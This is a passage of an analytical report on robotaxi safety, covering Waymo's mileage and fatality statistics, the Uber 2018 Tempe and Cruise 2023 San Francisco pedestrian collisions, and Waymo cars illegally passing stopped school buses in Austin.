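Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, still treat that report as a reference for how much evidence deployment requires. Kalra and Paddock used the lower death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated that 275 million miles were needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's total grew from 220.6 million miles in March 2026, according to its earlier figures, to 271.3 million in June. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million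 miles in about 16 months.

A fleet needs much more driving to measure its death rate accurately. Kalra and Paddock estimated that getting within 20 percent of the true rate would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Even at its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far.

### Two fatal crashes by June 2026

Waymo's cars have driven more than 238 million miles, and people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a passenger in another vehicle, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another car then hit and killed him. A Waymo spokesperson said the robotaxi was yielding to a pedestrian, according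 to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

The national death rate is a poor benchmark for these crashes because it counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, while Waymo's record includes any fatal crash that involves one of its cars. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive only about 136 million miles to show an improvement.

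Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven, but news reports describe only two involving Waymo. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6 percent of the time. This suggests Waymo's rate is lower, but the result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The evidence would be weaker if the news reports missed a fatal crash.

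With only two fatal crashes, Waymo would have met the standard at about 286 million miles. But in August 2026, another vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). This third fatal crash raises the requirement to about 352 million miles, assuming that the rate for human drivers in the original cities also applies to Dallas.

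None of these accounts describes Waymo's car as at fault. Leaving the crashes out for that reason would require leaving blameless human drivers out of the benchmark too, and judging fault by the same standard for both groups. If half of the 4,895 drivers were blameless, a fleet with no at-fault fatal crashes would need about 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven by June.

Two fatal crashes instead of six is a reduction of about two thirds, though with so few events the true figure could be much higher or lower. The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes therefore shouldn't be read as the same reduction in deaths.

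### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's total combines data from many versions of its software. Waymo points out that safety researchers often combine data this way, for example when they assess automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. This works for estimating a technology's average effect, but passengers ride with the current version, which may be safer or less safe than the average.

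If the injury-crash rate had doubled throughout April to June 2026, from 18 to 36 percent of the human rate, the total reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 79 percent, because those three months supplied 19 percent of all the miles. The reduction stayed at 82 percent, so a general deterioration of that size is unlikely, but a fault that affected one kind of junction could easily have gone unnoticed.

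The older miles may even make the current software look worse than it is. Waymo reports 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Its latest total is 79, so there were 45 in the next 200 million miles, or about 0.22 per million. Changes in how Waymo counts crashes may explain part of the drop. A separate Los Angeles Times analysis, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, also finds that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

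Outsiders can't check Waymo's crash record for each software version. According to Jang's pricing study, the federal crash reports for June 2025 to April 2026 use only three software labels, one of which covers about 99 percent of the crashes. A fatality comparison would also need 238 million miles, which would take about 14 months at the fleet's recent pace, so no single release is likely to drive far enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised this objection to mileage-based proof in 2017, and larger fleets have only partly overcome it.

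### New cities and freeways

Waymo's comparison covers only five of the 15 metropolitan areas it serves. Its record in the original cities is useful evidence about the new ones, though it is unclear how well that record applies there.

Insurers face this problem whenever a company enters a new city, because they have to set a price before there are any local crashes. Jang's pricing study uses a *credibility weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much an estimate relies on a city's own record:

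estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Phoenix had 2.90 reported crashes per million miles, including minor ones, against an average of 5.59 across four cities. Phoenix's own rate has a weight of 0.455 and the four-city average has the remaining 0.545, so the estimate for Phoenix is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. Austin had only 7 million miles of driving, and its observed rate of 10.15 has a weight of 0.115, so its estimate is about 6.1, close to the average.

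Jang predicts crash rates for cities with no local record by giving more weight to data from places with similar roads, population and past crashes. Boston resembles San Francisco, and Denver is closer to Austin and Phoenix. Boston's predicted rate has a 95 percent interval of 0.14 to 8.28 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to help much in setting a price.

Jang's middle estimate for Boston, 1.18, also looks too low, since every existing city in the study has a rate of at least 2.90. The published formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. For the version involved in nearly all the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about six, which would bring Boston's rate close to San Francisco's.

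Freeways are a bigger gap. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets because it has driven too little on freeways for a separate result. In the IIHS data, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. A low crash rate at city speeds is weak evidence of how the software handles traffic or a closed lane at 65 mph.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

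The crash record leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as the Route 101 incursion or illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* cites a CNN investigation that identified hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. That count doesn't include miles driven or a comparison with human drivers, so it can't show whether robotaxis behave this way more often than people do.

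Suppose a particular violation injures someone once in every 10,000 times it occurs. If a fleet commits it 500 times, the expected number of injuries is 0.05, which is too small to notice among Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The expected harm so far may be small, but the number of violations will grow with the fleet if nobody fixes the cause. Regulators couldn't detect a fault like this from the crash total until somebody had been hurt, and probably not until several people had, so to find it earlier they would have to count the violations directly.

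## Two pedestrian collisions: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Investigators with access to a car's data can sometimes work out why it hit a particular person, which crash totals don't show. They have reconstructed two collisions in unusual detail. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

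Both cars misread the scene (a perception error) and followed instructions that were wrong for the situation (a requirement error). Better sensors and more training data may fix perception errors, but they don't fix a wrong instruction, which stays in place until somebody notices it.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The Uber car was a modified Volvo XC90 that carried no passengers. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Just before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue, where the limit was 45 mph. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

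| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
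| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted an object's path. The software first classified the object and assigned it a goal typical of that class. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to work out likely paths.

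Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record a new series of positions, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or cyclist normally would. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time.

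At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past the pedestrian on the right, the side she was walking towards. It did not register an emergency until 0.3 seconds later, when that path was no longer clear.

### Why the misclassification was so dangerous

The perception error was that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Classifying objects is difficult for any driving system, and the NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes. Three design decisions made this one far more dangerous:

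- The software discarded an object's history when the class changed, although a person's past positions are the same whatever the software calls her.
- It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
- It did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

The last decision might have done little harm by itself. The software could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never did so with Herzberg, and each time it changed her classification, it erased the evidence that she was moving sideways.

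Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but its software had no goal for pedestrians who did so. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. The median on Mill Avenue also had brick paving that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling people not to cross.

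The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The collision falls mainly under ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise while every part works as designed.

### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

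If the danger remained, the software calculated whether braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car therefore would not brake hard if doing so could only reduce the speed at which it hit a person, for example to 10 mph.

In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The rulebook of Censi and colleagues avoids the mistake of not braking hard when a crash is unavoidable, because it counts a slower impact as a smaller violation.

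Removing the one-second delay alone would not have helped much. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Judging by its recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once under those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which allows braking to reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. That would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, with just over a third of the energy. These rough figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

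Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The concern had some basis, since other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of those crashes followed hard braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for using one with so few other protections.

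### Two backups that failed

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. The system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

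Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian braking was designed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between its system and Volvo's by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority. Both systems were working together by December 2018.

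The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

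The NTSB's own evidence gives reason to put more weight on Uber's part. Its report cites research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. Managers rarely checked the in-car video, yet in less than a year they had identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy. Uber made the operator its main protection in an emergency when it already had evidence that some operators weren't watching the road. This was an error in the test programme's requirements that better perception software would not have corrected.

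### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In an emergency it braked without the delay, even if braking could only reduce the impact. Two people rode in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

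Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. It reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation included several changes at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

By November 2019, the crash had changed Uber's own requirements far more than the law. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing on 26 March 2018, but the NTSB found that the state still had no process for reviewing the safety of a test programme in advance. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state grants a permit. It also asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them.

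### Twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then moved forward to pull over, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

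Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and published a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the analysis. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, notes that the analysis is heavily redacted (2024). Outsiders can therefore read the explanation but can't examine in detail how the collision detection worked.

Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software had correctly detected and tracked both. Afterwards, according to Carrier Management (2024), it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the Cruise car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

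The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging the pedestrian. Because of a mapping error, the software also didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and tried to move there. Exponent considered the mapping error a contributing factor rather than the main cause.

Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable, which may be true once the Nissan had thrown the woman into the Cruise car's path. But the Cruise software had been accurately tracking both her and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her, so it is fair to ask whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Koopman asked the same question about the Santa Monica collision.

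### Pulling over as a requirement error

Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, because a car that stays in its lane after a sideswipe blocks traffic and may cause a second crash. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it.

Both a perception error and Cruise's requirements contributed to the dragging. A correct classification of the impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the requirements let one uncertain classification decide whether the car should move. The car had just hit a pedestrian whom the software could no longer locate. A requirement to stay still until somebody had found her would have prevented the dragging, whether the software placed the impact at the front or the side.

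Moving the car with a person under it does far more harm than blocking a lane until help arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that the first counts as 10,000 units of harm and the second as 1. Moving is then justified only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. After a collision with a pedestrian, a detector that is right 99 percent of the time is not nearly accurate enough to establish that.

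Staying put after every contact would also block lanes unnecessarily, often over a scratch, because many robotaxi collisions are trivial. A better rule would depend on whom or what the car had hit. The car could pull over after brushing another car, but after hitting a pedestrian it would have to wait for a person to check before it moved.

Cruise updated its software and filed a recall with NHTSA in November 2023. It had already paused its driverless operations, so the update made no immediate difference to its robotaxi service.

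### What Cruise told regulators

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report for Cruise and GM on Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise filed it with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, so its account depends mainly on Cruise's records and the memories of Cruise's employees.

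More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, including some of the people who gave the briefings. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings, or may have done so, and Cruise's staff did not then tell those officials that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. What each audience received varied widely:

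| Audience | What Cruise showed or offered |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video in a meeting, then a full copy within hours |
| California DMV | The full video, according to Cruise; only part of it, according to the DMV |
| CPUC | An offer to show the full video, which Cruise employees say the agency declined |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video and a discussion of the dragging |
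| Journalists | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman |

The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. A forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. But even if Cruise's account is right, its staff knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the collision, and waited for regulators to ask about it.

Quinn Emanuel attributes much of this to Cruise's fixation on correcting early news reports that its car had caused the collision. Cruise was right that the Nissan had hit the woman first, but that did not excuse leaving out the dragging, which its own software had caused. Cruise's staff did not know about the dragging when they issued their first press statement, but they did not correct the statement once they found out.

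Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators in the briefings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although its 30-day report mentioned it, as Stanford CIS notes. In an agreement with the US Justice Department in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

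### The suspension, the fines and the end of the service

The Justice Department agreement included a $500,000 fine and deferred prosecution. Cruise had already agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024, and to pay $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC earlier that year. Losing the right to operate in California mattered much more than these sums, which were small for a subsidiary of GM.

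The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, calls the order a revocation in one passage and a suspension in another. Quinn Emanuel's report confirms that it was a suspension, which left open the possibility of reinstatement, but Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in the state.

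Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also cut 24 percent of its workforce in December 2023. GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The hearing paper gives a date two months earlier. GM kept the technology for the driver-assistance system in its private cars.

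### What California changed

In August 2023, after Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Under the rules of April 2026, the DMV can order such a cut, shorten a fleet's operating hours, or require a person in the car.

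Other parts of the rules address problems that the Cruise case exposed, although the hearing paper doesn't trace each one to Cruise. Companies with a deployment permit must now send the DMV their crash reports, which the earlier rules required only during testing. The DMV can act against a company that fails to answer a preliminary request for information. It can also act against a testing programme that poses an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", which could describe a car dragging someone it has hit.

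The rules are also relevant to Uber's problem with false alarms. During testing on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, companies must report hard braking and the type of object that triggered it. These reports should help reveal software that brakes for hazards that aren't there. They could also tempt a developer to suppress braking to keep the numbers down, so the DMV would need to compare the braking reports with the crash reports.

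Companies must also describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise could probably have met that requirement in 2023 by describing its pull-over manoeuvre, which would have seemed reasonable. An official would have had to ask what the car does when somebody is underneath it to find the flaw. The hearing paper mentions no rule that requires a car to check for a person underneath before it moves.

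## Stopped school buses in Austin, 2025–2026

Uber and Cruise corrected their software after their cars had killed or badly injured a pedestrian. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 26 times between August 2025 and March 2026 without a reported collision, so Waymo's crash record includes none of these violations.

### Why drivers have to wait

Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off students and showing its signals. These are flashing red lights and, on most buses, a stop sign that swings out from the side. On an undivided road, the rule applies to traffic in both directions. Drivers must stay stopped until the bus moves off, its driver waves them on or the signals stop. All 50 states have a similar law, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo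 over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

A stopped school bus can hide a child who is about to cross in front of it, so drivers have to wait even if the road looks empty. At an ordinary stop sign, they may go once the way is clear. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

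The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses. District police review the footage and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Atlanta's reports depend on someone catching a violation as it happens. A low count in another city may therefore only mean that violations weren't recorded.

### Getting out of the bus's way

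NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October 2025 because of a video from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off. Waymo replied that the bus was blocking a driveway and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

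Waymo's engineers identified one cause that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Some cars waiting at a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road.

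In rulebook terms, the software ranked "don't hold up a bus" above "stay stopped for a school bus". Waymo had the feature before September, but the wrong ranking caused no known trouble until the new predictions triggered it. Testing the prediction software alone could have missed the problem, because the danger came from how the planner used the prediction.

An internal Waymo committee ordered an urgent update on 30 October, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file one, and the company did so on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

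The recall report links 12 citations to this fault, the earliest from 25 September. Austin ISD recorded 19 violations between 19 August and mid-November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo may not have received every citation when it filed the report. If it had, at least seven of the violations had some other cause, which an update aimed at this fault might not have fixed.

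### Violations before and after the update

Waymo told Austin ISD in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations came after that letter. CBS News reports another on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB knows of one on 14 January, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one on 25 March.

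| Period | Violations in Austin | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025, before the update | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 17 November 2025, during installation | 5 | 2.7 |
| 18 November 2025 to 25 March 2026, after the update | at least 7 | 0.4 |

The five violations in the middle row show that Waymo reassured the district too early. They don't show that the update failed, because those cars may not have received it yet. If school holidays took up about four weeks of the last period, the rate in term time was about 0.5 violations a week, about 60 percent lower than before the update. The update seems to have helped, unless the district left many later violations unpublished.

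Some of the later violations were serious. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). On 19 December, a car slowed but didn't fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying*.

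On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

NHTSA counted incidents from more sources, and probably over a longer time, so that finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Austin figures. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the following 50 weeks, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by 73 percent. Outsiders can't check NHTSA's actual numbers because its filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*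 (2026).

### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The violation of 12 January 2026 is the best documented. The NTSB opened an investigation into the Austin incidents on 23 January (case HWY26FH007), and on 3 March it published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The morning was clear and dry.

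1. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

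Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people. The software initially did better than those five drivers, and it might have obeyed the law if the agent had answered correctly. But the incident doesn't show how often human drivers comply, because the NTSB doesn't say how many others stopped and waited. The driver behind the Waymo may also have thought it was safe to go because the Waymo went.

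Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to request help. The NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, human drivers who broke the law led the software to request help even though its own decision was correct.

### What the question assumed

The design relied on an agent several states away to see the signals at least as well as the car did. The NTSB hasn't said what the agent's screen showed. A flashing light can look dark in a still image or a choppy video, and a stop arm looks thin when seen edge-on, so the agent could easily have made an honest mistake.

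A remote agent's answer can also be out of date. A driver at the scene would usually have watched the bus pull up and open its doors, but a remote agent joins partway through and answers about a moment that may already have passed. Even a correct "No" can become wrong within seconds if the bus driver then switches on the signals, so the car has to keep checking them after it gets an answer.

Waymo's software is supposed to be able to reject an agent's advice. In Austin, it stopped for a school bus, then acted on an agent's wrong answer and drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. It is unclear whether the software no longer detected the arms or detected them and followed the agent's answer anyway.

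A simple calculation shows why the answer shouldn't have settled the matter. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 percent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A car that always obeyed the agent would then drive past an active bus in about one in six of these cases, although the agents are right 98 percent of the time. The true risk could be higher because the agent and the software may be using the same poor image.

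A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children instead of making it wait until the bus leaves. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car proceed near a school bus, or make the car wait until it has detected the stop arms folding in.

Weeks before the incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain the criteria that the software or an agent uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. NHTSA also asked how Waymo designs and changes the agents' interface.

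### What the Senate inquiry could not find out

Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all of them refused to disclose how often those staff help their cars, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Without that number, nobody outside a company can calculate an error rate from a known mistake, which could be one wrong answer in a hundred questions or one in a million.

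The inquiry also found that the delay between car and agent varied widely, and that each company set its own limit for a dangerous delay. Waymo was the only company with agents abroad. A substantial share of its agents had no US driving licence, which may well matter when they answer questions about American traffic law. The agent who answered "No" worked in Michigan, however, so basing every agent in the United States wouldn't have prevented this violation.

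The violation on East Oltorf Street contradicts Waymo's assurance to Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey wants NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is working on a bill to regulate it.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo said in its recall report that the fault caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Both points are relevant, since a robotaxi that passes a bus slowly while monitoring every direction is less dangerous than a driver reading a text message. But its sensors can't detect people hidden behind the bus, just as they couldn't detect the girl behind the SUV in Santa Monica.

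The absence of collisions is also weak evidence because there were so few violations. If each of the 26 violations had the same independent chance of causing a collision, seeing no collisions would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a chance above about 11 percent. The real chance is surely much lower, but no one should measure it by letting cars pass more stopped buses.

Waymo also argues that its cars do better than people. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). In January he said the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

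Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin ISD police had issued more than 7,000 violations when Waymo had received 24, so Waymo's share was about one in 290. If the 7,000 covers a full school year and Waymo's 24 only the first five months, its share was closer to one in 150. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than that share of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses. Waymo hasn't published that share for Austin. Koopman roughly estimates that its cars were perhaps 10 times worse than human drivers, but he doesn't show his calculation.

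Dividing Austin's violations by Waymo's national total of thousands of encounters wouldn't give a reliable rate, because it would leave out violations in places without cameras on the buses. The total may also include encounters with buses that had their signals off, when drivers don't have to stop. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so the agency may be able to make a proper comparison.

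Austin's police point instead to repeat violations. About 98 percent of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is unfair in one respect, because its fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does. But all its cars run much the same software, and a company that has received a dozen citations for the same mistake knows about it. Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

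### Two windows in the school day

The district asked Waymo to stop operating its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment" (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

Under the request, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. A reader of Koopman's post also suggested that a rare weakness may be worth tolerating if robotaxis prevent many injuries overall.

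That argument is weak because halting service entirely was not the only alternative. Koopman mentions less drastic ones, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to keep away from stops. Waymo accepted an interim remedy for another fault in its May 2026 recall of cars that might slow but not stop at a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The district could reasonably ask Waymo to avoid certain streets at certain hours, even though guaranteed obedience was too much to ask of any driver.

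### When a defect counts as fixed

Whether the November update worked depends on how broadly NHTSA defines the defect. The recall report describes cars that drove on to avoid holding up a priority vehicle. On 12 January, the car drove on after an agent gave it a wrong answer, so the update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the violation. NHTSA's December letter defines the behaviour under investigation more broadly, as passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is out. Under that definition, Waymo hadn't fixed the problem by 17 November.

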